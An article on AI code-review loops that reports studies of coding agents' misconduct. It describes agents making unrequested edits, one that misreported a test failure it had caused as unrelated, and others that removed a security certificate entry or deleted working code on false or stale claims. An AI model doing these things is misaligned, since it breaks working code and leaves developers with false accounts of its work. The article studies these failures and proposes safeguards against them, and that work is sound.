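These results depend on the benchmark's tests, which a reviewer of new code would not have. Farrag therefore reran the filter with only the examples in the written requirement, which the reviewer can see. The table shows the results for six current models on the audited Python programs.

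| Tests available to the filter | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| The benchmark's full tests | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Only the examples in the requirement | 8.6% | 1.2% |

The visible examples did as well as the full tests, partly because many of the benchmark's tasks have no tests beyond those examples. But both also led to the same decisions on the HumanEval tasks that do have more tests, when the input generator was the same. With the full tests, the filter overturned 62 false rejections, 39 of them by comparing the two versions on generated inputs, which needs no stored answers.

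Those 62 were about a third of the 195 false rejections, whereas the original filter had removed more than half. Many of the remaining rejections were justified. In 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of those cases. Of these 64, it supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's in two. When Farrag counted only programs with no known defect, the filter overturned 30 of 58 rejections.

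However, the filter could do harm in a real review loop. In the timeout change, the versions with 5 and 5000 both pass the existing tests, which never involve a slow server, and both return the same rate for every currency. Unless one of the generated inputs includes a slow server, the filter will discard the most important finding of the review as unnecessary. Farrag warns more generally that a project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour that a change adds.

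The rule for a failing fix has a similar weakness, since a reviewer can describe a real bug but propose a bad fix. A safer version would discard the fix and keep the finding for another check. Farrag also tried the filter without this rule, so that only identical behaviour could overturn a rejection. The filter still lowered false rejections from 12.5% to 10.0%.

### Fixed checks in place of a model's diagnosis

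Another option is to have ordinary software find the problems and use a model only to repair them. The best comparison comes from outside programming. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), models translated logic, scheduling and planning problems into formal specifications, which a program called a solver used to work out the answers. Like code, such a specification can run without errors and still be wrong.

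In one arrangement, the model that wrote a specification also reviewed and rewrote it. This broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%), more than it repaired. In the other, fixed checks diagnosed the faults. For example, they tested whether the specification declared as many objects as the problem mentioned and whether its goal could be reached. A model still wrote the repair, but the software kept it only if the repaired specification ran and the checks found fewer faults than before. This broke 110 of 8,528 correct specifications (1.3%).

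Both the fixed checks and the rule for accepting repairs contribute to the difference. Adding the rule to the model's own diagnosis improved accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points on average. Replacing that diagnosis with the fixed checks, while keeping the rule, added another 7.1 points.

On the logic problems, with two Claude models, the fixed checks also wrongly flagged 42.6% of the correct specifications, compared with 90.6% for the models' own reviews. The acceptance rule then blocked 94.6% of the rewrites that would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. So a check that is often wrong can still be safe if something reliable screens the repairs before they are accepted.

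The percentages are for formal specifications and may be quite different for code. Compilers, type checkers and tests serve as the fixed checks for code, and a loop can likewise keep a repair only if the check that prompted it now passes and no other check has started to fail. But the researchers had to write separate checks for each formal language, and those checks didn't catch a missing requirement if the specification still ran cleanly. Checks on code can miss requirements in the same way. A compiler can't check that the site waits the intended five seconds, although a team that keeps confusing seconds with milliseconds could write a rule that flags any time limit under 100.

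### Which findings can demand a change

Vaccarino and colleagues also treat weak hints, such as a suspicious choice of words, as advice that can never trigger a rewrite by itself. Severity labels can do the same job in a review loop. Anthropic's hosted reviewer uses three, which suggest a simple rule for the coding agent:

| Label | Meaning | What the loop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Important | A bug to fix before the merge | Send it to the agent once a check has confirmed it |
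| Nit | A minor issue that need not delay the merge | List it for the author, with no automatic edit |
| Pre-existing | A bug that was there before the change | Open a separate task if it is serious |

The guard on `limit` would be a nit at most. Anthropic's documentation has a similar example, in which a function that silently returns 0 on malformed input is labeled "Nit".

By default, none of these labels blocks a merge, but the reviewer publishes a machine-readable count of findings for each label, such as `{"normal": 2, "nit": 1, "pre_existing": 0}`, where `normal` means Important. The software running a loop could call the coding agent only when the `normal` count is above zero.

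A severity label does not show that a finding is true. In one case that Lin and colleagues describe, CodeRabbit reported an endless loop and labelled it "Critical". The developer explained that the server decides whether there is another page to load, so the loop ends normally. Reviewers can also use the top label too freely, as Atomic Object's reviewer did with "must-fix". The verifier should therefore be able to lower a finding's severity as well as reject it, as the alexop.dev verifier can.

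Some teams have the reviewer judge the worth of each finding before anyone sees it. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, studied Kleene, a review system at the Japanese property technology company GA technologies. Developers run it on their own code before they open a pull request. To report an issue, Kleene's reviewing agents must answer yes to three questions:

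- Could it cause a fault in production or become a burden later?
- Does it affect other people who write the same kind of code?
- Would the reasons persuade the developer?

Over 65 days, Kleene let through 7,697 of its 13,287 candidate findings and withheld the other 42% or so. Of the 1,799 candidates that cited a rule drawn from the company's past reviews, Kleene let through 885 and recorded a code change for 190. Nobody checked whether it was right to withhold the rest of this group. A recorded change also doesn't mean that the finding was correct or that a developer agreed with it, because Kleene can make the repair itself in its automatic mode.

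A team with a long review history could instead train a small model to predict which findings its developers will reject. Lin and colleagues tried this and reached an F1 score of 76%, compared with 64% for large models that were only prompted. (F1 combines the share of predicted rejections that are right with the share of actual rejections found.) The gain may be smaller than it looks, because when developers reject 56.3% of comments, predicting a rejection every time gives an F1 score of 72% for the rejected comments.

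The comments in Kleene's records also show why software should not treat every finding as a request for an edit. Asada and colleagues read 79 comments that cited any of 12 selected rules, and 45 of them asked for no change. In 27 of those 45, the reviewer wrote that the rule applied but put off the change or considered the rule's aim already met. One comment on another change noted duplicated code but requested no edit, because a linked issue already covered it. If a loop starts a new round whenever the reviewer writes a comment, a comment like that will make the agent work on code the reviewer was willing to leave alone. A separate field for whether the finding requires an edit would prevent this.

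## Telling the coding agent how to respond to findings

Even when every finding is true, a coding agent can enlarge a change through overreach, and the extra edits may break code that worked.

### Imbue's experiment

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a test of one round of review and repair. One coding agent, the implementer, wrote a change. A reviewer agent commented on it, and a second coding agent, the fixer, edited the change to address the comments. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and could not see the others' conversations.

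The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming work. They involved two projects, the server automation tool Ansible and the web browser qutebrowser. The implementer and the fixer ran in Claude Code. The reviewer was either Anthropic's hosted reviewer or Vet, an open-source one. Imbue scored each change before and after the repairs, using tests the fixer could not see. It ran the tests four times on each version and kept the lowest score so that a lucky pass would not count.

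The average score did not change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials it stayed the same. Some repairs improved the code without changing the score. In one qutebrowser task, the implementer had forgotten to set a flag, so the program repeated its setup on every call. The fixer set the flag, but no test covered it. The score rose on a few tasks. One Ansible change initially passed 22 of its 23 tests. After the reviewer found two problems, every version of the fixer Imbue tried got it to pass all 23.

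Imbue then had Vet review 15 changes that already passed all their tests. Vet flagged eight of them, six for needing more tests and two for real errors or possible edge cases. After the repairs, one of the 15 changes had a regression. With so few changes, the true regression rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

Imbue's main example shows how such a regression happens. Claude Opus had correctly fixed the way qutebrowser scales percentages in colour values. Vet pointed out that the change had no tests and reasonably asked for some covering percentages and boundary values. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, wrote the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which nobody had mentioned. The new rounding made an existing test of the colour `rgba(255, 255, 255, 1.0)` fail, but Sonnet logged the failure as unrelated to its changes and finished. Imbue calls such unrequested changes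 overreach and found them in many of the regressions.

### Longer comments and larger edits

The length of the comments made a large difference to Sonnet. In one Ansible task, Opus had reworked the code that connects to SELinux, a Linux security system, and its version passed 16 of 17 tests. The reviewer reported a memory leak, a typo and some unused code. Imbue gave Sonnet these findings either as summaries of under 1,000 characters or as full comments of over 6,000, which included the reviewer's reasoning.

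Given the summaries, Sonnet dealt with all three problems in four lines of program code, which still passed 16 of the 17 tests. Given the full comments, it restructured the connection across eight files and changed 113 lines, and the result passed only 8 tests. All nine tests of the new work failed. The other eight covered older behaviour and must all have passed, one more than before, so a team running only its existing tests would have seen a slight improvement.

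Imbue measured the number of lines the fixer changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks:

| Fixer and comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, full comments | 11 | 58 |
| Opus, summaries | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet, full comments | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet, summaries | 19 | 160 |

A few trials account for much of this difference. If each row covers 16 trials, Sonnet changed about 736 lines with full comments, 343 of them in a single trial. Without the largest trial in each row, Sonnet's averages fall to about 26 lines with full comments and 10 with summaries. The gap remains, but most of Sonnet's repairs were probably modest.

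Imbue thinks the long analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach and get it wrong. A team can give the analysis to the model that verifies the findings and send the coding agent only the affected line, the failure and the smallest correction.

### Permission to skip a finding

Imbue's original prompt told the fixer to fix the issues in the review comments. Imbue also tried softer prompts, such as telling the fixer to address an issue only "when you are confident the fix is correct", or to skip any issue where it was not confident. All the softer prompts reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its severe regressions, and their exact wording made little difference. Opus, which had rarely overreached, behaved much as before.

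This change is easy to make and probably a good one. But Imbue gives no counts for the comparison, and severe regressions were already rare, so a few lucky runs could make it look as if the change had eliminated them. Imbue also doesn't report how many real problems the fixer skipped once it had permission to. It recommends having people review those.

### Why agents comply

One reason is that the instructions demand an edit. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports after applying the developers' own fix for each bug. The right response was to leave the program alone. (The agents could add tests or documentation without penalty.) Across five models, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. For two of the models, the researchers also varied the instruction:

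| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the program alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the program alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug did not help by itself. With either of the last two instructions, Sonnet recognised in about 80% of runs that the bug had already been fixed, but it often edited the program anyway unless the instruction allowed it to leave the program unchanged. More thinking time hardly helped GPT-5.4 mini, which decided correctly 61.5% of the time at the lowest setting and 65.8% at the highest. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training causes the unnecessary edits, because nearly all training tasks require a change.

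Agents also tend to accept what they are told about their work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* measured this with 365 tasks in which an agent started with correct work and then received a message falsely blaming it for a later problem. The agent could not reach the outside system that would have disproved the message, so the best response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. Across fourteen models running in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged the work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax M2.7).

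In one task, a manager blamed an approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out that removing the certificate's entry would disable secure connections and that no replacement existed, but it removed the entry anyway. The weaker models mostly accepted that the work was at fault and acted on that, while the stronger ones more often found the evidence in favour of the work and still damaged it.

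These were general agent tasks, and a review finding is usually easier to check because the agent can read the code. But agents can act on a written claim even when the code contradicts it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file. It removed a median of 198 lines in those runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped all the rewrites. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment, with or without the sentence.

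The third reason is that models tend to write defensive, elaborate code. Ronacher (2026) complains in *The Coming Loop* that models respond to each local failure with a local defence when they should make the failure impossible. A loop that adds one small defence per round makes a program look sturdier while people understand it less and less. In the timeout change, the usual response to the finding about negative values of `limit` is to add a guard. An agent could instead delete the parameter, since no caller sets it, and hard-code the five seconds in the function. A negative limit would then be impossible, and the original diff would shrink from 12 lines to 10.

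Ronacher is reporting experience, but Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in the 530 working repairs that strayed furthest from the original code. Of these, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% solved the whole task from scratch when a local repair would have worked. Another 34.7% changed the function's return value or side effects, which could break code that relies on it. The models rewrote the most code when fixing mistakes in list slice boundaries, the kind of bug they repaired most reliably, so the large rewrites were not limited to bugs that were hard to fix.

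The habit also depends on what training rewards. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to repair programs. When they rewarded only working repairs, its average excess change was 0.189 on the scale they used for the other models. When they also rewarded small edits, the excess fell to 0.050, and the share of working repairs rose from 73.5% to 78.2%.

The developer Simon Willison commented in the Hacker News thread *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary* that he had not noticed over-editing in Claude Code or Codex "in quite a while". He may well be right about his own work. Zhu and colleagues gave models a single request without an agent's tools, and Goel and colleagues found little unneeded code from agents working alone. Neither result covers an agent responding to a list of review findings.

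### Recording what the agent has checked

Simply telling an agent to stand firm makes it ignore real mistakes. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, proposes that the agent write down what it has checked before it reads any criticism. The record lists the main claims about the work, the evidence for each and the agent's confidence. For the timeout change, it might look like this:

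| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the server's rate when the server replies | Existing tests pass | 0.98 |
| Gives up after five seconds | None yet | 0.80 |
| Passes other errors to the caller | Read the code, no test | 0.90 |

When a complaint arrives, the agent finds the claim it concerns and follows a simple rule:

| Confidence in the claim | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
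|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Keep the code and ask which case fails | Test the reported failure and edit only if it is real |
| Below 0.5 | Ask one question before editing | Fix that part and leave the rest |

The finding about the wrong unit is specific, so the agent would test it despite a confidence of 0.80, see the failure and fix it. If a comment said the timeout "seems fragile", the agent would reply with a question.

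Bui tested the method on Gemini models with simulated users. In one set of coding sessions, agents edited files after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. With the record, they did so after 23% to 50%. In another test, a reviewer challenged one requirement of a finished patch, and hidden tests determined whether the reviewer was right. Agents broke requirements after 9.1% to 21.2% of mistaken challenges without the record, and after 0% to 9.1% with it. With the record, more final patches passed for three of the four models, but slightly fewer passed for the fourth.

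The agent has to write the record before reading the complaint. Bui showed this with 20 reports and calculations, each reviewed by five models:

| Method | Good drafts spoiled after mistaken criticism | Flawed drafts fixed after valid criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

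Most of the mistaken complaints in these experiments were short objections without a failing case. A false finding from a code reviewer usually comes with an explanation and a line number, so it may be harder for the coding agent to reject.

In a loop, it makes sense to write the record after the tests pass and before the review starts. If a fresh session does the repairs, as in Imbue's experiment, the software can pass the record to that session. The record should include only checks that somebody ran, because Bui found that agents sometimes copied a mistaken complaint into a later record as fact.

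### Fix, decline, defer or ask

Many developers already give their agents some rules for receiving a review. skills.sh's *receiving code review*, a set of instructions with more than 235,000 installs, tells an agent to verify each comment before acting on it, push back with technical reasons and test every fix separately. The number of installs does not show that the instructions work, but they address the right problem. A loop also needs a definite response to each finding, one that the surrounding software can record. Four responses cover the timeout change:

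| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | The problem is real and worth a change | Change 5 to 5000 and add the slow-server test |
| Decline | The finding is false, or the repair is not worth the extra code | No guard on `limit`, because every caller uses the default |
| Defer | The problem is real but the change neither causes nor exposes it | The page requests the same rate again for every price it shows |
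| Ask | The answer depends on what the site is supposed to do | May the checkout page charge customers at yesterday's rate? |

The tool in agent-reviews' *Break the bot review doom loop* gives its agent simpler instructions. The agent fixes true findings, explains why it won't fix false ones, and asks the developer when it is uncertain. It can't decline a finding that is true but trivial, so a reviewer that keeps finding valid nits could keep the agent adding code.

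**Fixing** needs a limit on what else the agent may touch, and a test run after each repair. In the qutebrowser case, the agent did run the tests but misjudged the failure. Running the failing test again without the new edits would have settled the matter. If the agent has not committed its edits yet, it can do this with three commands:

```
git stash
pytest path/to/failing_test.py
git stash pop
```

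When a test fails, the agent can set aside its edits to existing files, rerun the test, and then restore the edits. If the test passes without those edits, they caused the failure. The software running the loop can make the same comparison automatically, so the agent does not have to judge its own work.

**Declining a finding** requires a reason that someone else can check. *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* describes a reviewer that, for security reasons, saw only the diff and raised every concern it could not rule out. The coding agent could look at the rest of the program, but when a comment was wrong, it either tried to fix something anyway or gave up. The developer then explained to the agent how little the reviewer could see and let it dismiss, fix or escalate each comment separately. Under the new instructions, failing to confirm a concern does not count as dismissing it.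 The agent must check and then either fix the problem or state what it found. The developer says the loop now ends in an approval more often, but gives no figures.

The agent in *Resolving 41 Code Review Comments in a Single Session* listed all 41 comments from an automated reviewer, fixed 36, and gave reasons of this kind for leaving the other five. It declined to add a cache because the program already had one, and clearing the inner cache would have left old data in the outer one. It declined to reuse connections because they belonged to users with different permissions. It declined to add retries because the layer below already retried failed requests. If each layer tries three times, one failure leads to nine requests. It didn't add a name for an error code because the protocol itself defines the code. It left monitoring code for a separate pull request because the current one already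 touched 32 files.

These reasons are specific enough for a developer to check in a few minutes, although the account doesn't mention anyone doing so. The agent still accepted 88% of the comments. In the CodeRabbit discussions that Lin and colleagues studied, developers rejected more than half. The comparison is loose, because the comments and projects were different and that rejection rate is probably an overestimate, but it suggests that an agent allowed to decline comments may still accept more of them than a person would.

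**Deferring** is common among developers. Cynthia and colleagues quote one who accepted a comment about error codes and promised to deal with it in a follow-up pull request. In a loop, the agent should only write down the task. If another agent automatically picks up every deferred task, the same code gets added in a different pull request, which is then reviewed too. A person should therefore choose which tasks are worth doing.

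**Asking** suits comments that are ambiguous or depend on a product decision. Tessl's *receiving code review*, a copy of the same popular instructions, has an example in which a developer asks for six fixes and the agent understands only four. The agent asks about the other two before starting any of the six, since they may be related. An agent should also recognise when a comment is only a question. A grading guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) states that "a critique is not a work order". If a reviewer asks why a function is slow, the agent should explain why and let the developer decide whether to make it faster.

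An instruction that combines the four responses might read:

```
These comments are claims about the code. Check each one, then choose:

The coding agent should give each finding one of four responses. It should choose FIX if the problem is real and either breaks the stated purpose or harms a user today, and then make the smallest edit that solves it. It should choose DECLINE if the claim is wrong or the repair is not worth the extra code, and name the line, test or caller that shows this. It should choose DEFER if the problem is real but this change neither causes nor exposes it, and describe the problem in one sentence without starting on it. It should choose ASK if the answer depends on what the site should do, and then ask one question and leave the code alone.

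A round with no edits is a valid result.
Handle one comment at a time and run the tests after each fix. If a test
fails, run it without your edit before you call the failure unrelated.
```

Nobody has tested this wording as a whole. The sentence about a round with no edits has the best support, from the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues.

### Agents that wave away real bugs

An agent that is allowed to decline will sometimes decline wrongly. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave agents 150 bug reports for which a weaker model had already added a faulty repair, so the bug looked fixed but was still there. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the program unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When agents were also told that doing nothing was acceptable, those shares rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. A review loop creates the same situation whenever a first repair is incomplete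 and the reviewer reports the problem again.

The instruction did no harm on bugs that nobody had tried to fix. Sonnet solved 72.5% of them with it and 72.0% without it. The risk is therefore greatest from the second round on, when the code contains earlier repairs.

Rules that tell the agent to stand firm can make it much less likely to fix real bugs. When Bui sent valid bug reports to Gemini 3.5 Flash halfway through a task, such rules led it to leave the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of them. With the written record, the agent attempted a fix for all 11 reports it received. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* tested a rule that told agents to undo verified work only if they had new evidence they could check, which cut the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2% for two models. That rule may also lead agents to leave real faults unfixed, but the benchmark didn't measure this because every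 accusation in it was false.

Whether firmness helps depends on how many findings are valid. In Bui's test with reports, agents without a record spoiled 54.7% of the good drafts and failed to fix 4% of the flawed ones. Agents with a record spoiled 12% and failed to fix 8%. Suppose there are 100 findings and half are valid. The first group would make 50 × 0.547 + 50 × 0.04, or about 29 mistakes, and the second about 10. If 95 are valid, the first group would make about 7 mistakes and the second about 8, and a missed bug may well do more harm than an unnecessary edit. The difference between 4% and 8% is a single draft, so the share of valid findings at which firmness stops helping is very uncertain. Firmness should therefore help most in later rounds, when real bugs are rare.

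The agent's stated reason may also be wrong, because agents often misread code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that 13.5% of coding agents' claims about existing code were faulty, compared with 5.5% of their claims about what the task required. Most of the errors about existing code misstated what the code does, and "this can't happen because the caller already checks it" is that kind of claim. A reviewer that sees only the diff can't refute it. In the loop from *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop*, a reviewer of this kind reads the agent's explanations, and many of the developer's projects merge a change automatically once the reviewer approves it. One confident mistake about the surrounding code could then get a real bug merged.

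A loop can reduce this risk by treating serious findings differently from minor ones. If the agent declines a finding that the reviewer labelled "Important", the software can send the finding and the agent's reason to a person, or at least to a separate model that can read the whole program and run tests. If it declines a nit, no further review is needed. For the timeout change, a developer would have to confirm any decision to leave the limit at 5, but would not be told about the missing guard.

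## What review and revision gain

A loop that enlarges a change can still be worth running if it removes enough bugs. Imbue's single round of review and repair left the average test score about the same, but other experiments have found large gains. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same 116 contest problems of medium or high difficulty. Each model wrote a Python program for every problem, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. The experiment scored both the drafts and the final programs on hidden tests.

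| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Faulty drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

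A single review by Claude fixed nearly four fifths of GPT-5.5's faulty programs. Claude's reviews did not improve its own drafts, which had few faults, and GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's drafts worse.

Xiang and colleagues read some of the changed programs and found that helpful reviews tended to fix one faulty part and keep the rest, while harmful ones tended to replace a working design. GPT-5.5 once replaced a sorted list with a different data structure, and the new version failed the hidden tests. The reviewer was prompted to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and given a whole program to fill in, which may have encouraged such replacements. Some repairs were trivial. One of Claude's only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring software from reading the solution.

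A team that could choose which model wrote its code would have done better to use Claude without a review. Claude's unreviewed drafts were correct slightly more often than GPT-5.5's drafts after Claude had reviewed them, and they cost $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44. Newer versions have since replaced both models, so the ranking is of little use now.

### Bugs that get past the tests

Review can help more when a change already passes the existing tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines 90 changes that agents made to Django, a Python web framework, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Stricter tests, followed by a recheck of every label, showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort. They could read the repository and write and run their own tests.

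| Reviewer | Wrong changes rejected at low effort | Wrong changes rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |

In most of these rejections, the reviewer identified the defect that the stricter tests had exposed. A review cost about nine cents on average with Opus and less than half a cent with Haiku.

Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 8.6% of the correct ones. Shen and colleagues count about 17 wrong changes in every 100 Django changes that pass the ordinary tests. An average reviewer from the experiment would reject about 7 of those 17, let 10 through, and also reject about 7 of the correct changes. Catching 7 wrong changes that the tests missed is well worth a few dollars. But an agent that acted on every rejection would be editing a correct change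 about half the time. Most of the complaints about correct changes applied equally to the official fix.

These numbers may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them was defensible.

### A second model's opinion

In October 2026 the developer paddo published a log of code reviews by a second model. Claude reviews each change first, then Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews it, and Claude checks the second reviewer's findings against the code. The log covers about five weeks and has 51 reviews by a second model of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timeout, and another let one user read another user's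 files. About one in four of the second model's findings was wrong.

paddo calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark", for several reasons. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort. Some new code arrived between the two reviews, so Claude never had a chance to catch the bugs in it. A single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases, and it went through round after round, with some of the later bugs possibly coming from earlier fixes. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them.

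The log also doesn't show what a second Claude review would have found. Reviews by the same model differ somewhat from run to run, so a second one would probably have caught some of the 44 serious bugs. But paddo's other tests suggest that some misses recur across runs. When paddo replayed a real change four times, Claude Opus failed the same two tests each time, while Gemini 4 Argon always passed them.

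Song (2026) made the missing comparison in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, though mostly on material other than code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many as the mixed pair, and that small difference could be chance, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer for this material.

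Code made up only a third of the material, and on code Claude's own review scored higher than GPT-5.4's when false findings counted against the score. A second model also makes mistakes. In a rough keyword search, Song found 136 false findings, out of 1,995, in which a reviewer from another company reported that a real feature or tool did not exist. A coding agent that acted on such a finding would replace working code with something familiar to the reviewer.

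### Repairs driven by a failing test

Without tests, the small models that kept revising their own edits broke correct programs far more often than they repaired faulty ones. A failing test is evidence that something is wrong, and the loop can stop once the test passes.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models on short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP. Whenever a program failed its tests, the model received the error message and tried again, up to four times. These retries raised every model's share of solved problems, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on MBPP. The first two rounds of repair produced 76% to 95% of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved 120 of the 164 HumanEval problems on the first attempt, then 16, 6, 5 and 1 more in the four rounds of repair.

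No round could lower a score, because the loop stopped as soon as the tests passed and the same tests then decided the score. Code with a bug that the tests didn't cover would have counted as a success.

Part of the gain also comes from having more attempts and a test that recognises a good one. Arimbur compared repair with five independent attempts at each problem. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with independent attempts, and repair used less than half as many tokens. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with independent attempts, at 79.9% against 76.8%. (The independent attempts also used more randomness, so the comparison isn't exact.)

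Real projects rarely have a test for behaviour that nobody has written yet. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the work between two agents. The first writes a test from the bug report and the original code, without seeing any attempted repair. The surrounding software accepts the test only if it fails on the original code, then locks it so that the repairing agent can't weaken it. The second agent revises its repair up to five times, stopping once the test passes.

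The table shows the share of issues that agents solved in these experiments.

| Repairing agent and benchmark | No added test | Test by the same model | Test by GPT-5.6 | One of the benchmark's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% |

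Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none. Only 22% of its tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's. A wrong test steers the agent towards the wrong behaviour and gives it a reason to keep going. In the timeout change, a wrong test might check for an error message after five seconds, when the page is supposed to show the last known rate. Training helped a good deal. After Tao and colleagues trained one Qwen model to write tests and another to use them, the pair solved 72.6%.

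The gain can also disappear if the loop keeps revising code whether or not it already works. In an experiment in *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), agents had to revise their code three times regardless. When agents had a detailed record of the latest run, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, compared with 68.7% when they had no such evidence. For agents with the record, that share fell to 67.3% after the second revision. By the end, agents in 16% of the runs had produced a correct program and then broken it.

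### The Claude Code team's revert figures

The share of changes that the Claude Code team reverts fell by more than 40%, even as the team merged more than twice as many changes. That is a good result for a team that has handed most of the code reading to models. It shows that heavy use of automated review is compatible with fewer reverts per change, at least at a company with Anthropic's resources.

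The comparison between June and September can't show how much of the improvement came from review. Anthropic was already running its automated reviewer on nearly every pull request in March, so the reviewer's introduction doesn't explain the later improvement. The process Wang describes also has many other safeguards. Claude runs the tests and the build before a pull request is opened. Further automatic checks and a separate security review follow, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. After the merge, employees try new features before the public does, the release is gradual, and engineers can quickly switch a feature off.

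That last layer may lower the revert rate without preventing any bugs, because an engineer who can switch off a faulty feature has less need to revert the change that introduced it. The rate also depends on the size of each pull request, since splitting the same work into smaller ones increases the number of pull requests without adding bugs.

The share of changes that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 50 of them, then merges 2,000 and reverts 60. The share has fallen from 5% to 3%, a drop of 40%, but the team has ten more reverts. A better test of review would compare similar changes from the same months, some with the review loop and some without.

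### Growth that test scores leave out

Most of these studies score a program by whether it passes tests, so a two-line repair and a 200-line repair get the same score. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) gives some idea of how much editing these scores miss. GPT-5.5 took a second look at patches for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without running tests. The second pass solved eight more tasks and broke two that had been solved. It also changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both before and after, or nearly eleven for every newly solved task. Some of those edits may have fixed problems the tests don't cover, as some of the repairs in Imbue's experiment did, but the score doesn't distinguish such fixes from padding.

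Passing tests is weak evidence that anyone would want the code. In one task in *Needle in the Repo* (2026), an agent has to extend an addition function to more types of number, one step at a time. Of 23 agent configurations, 17 pasted in a separate copy of the function for each type, and all the tests passed. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which project maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. In their own data, 89% of the unneeded code they checked changed what the program does, for instance by hiding an error on a nearby input, which makes such code a risk even if nobody minds reading it.

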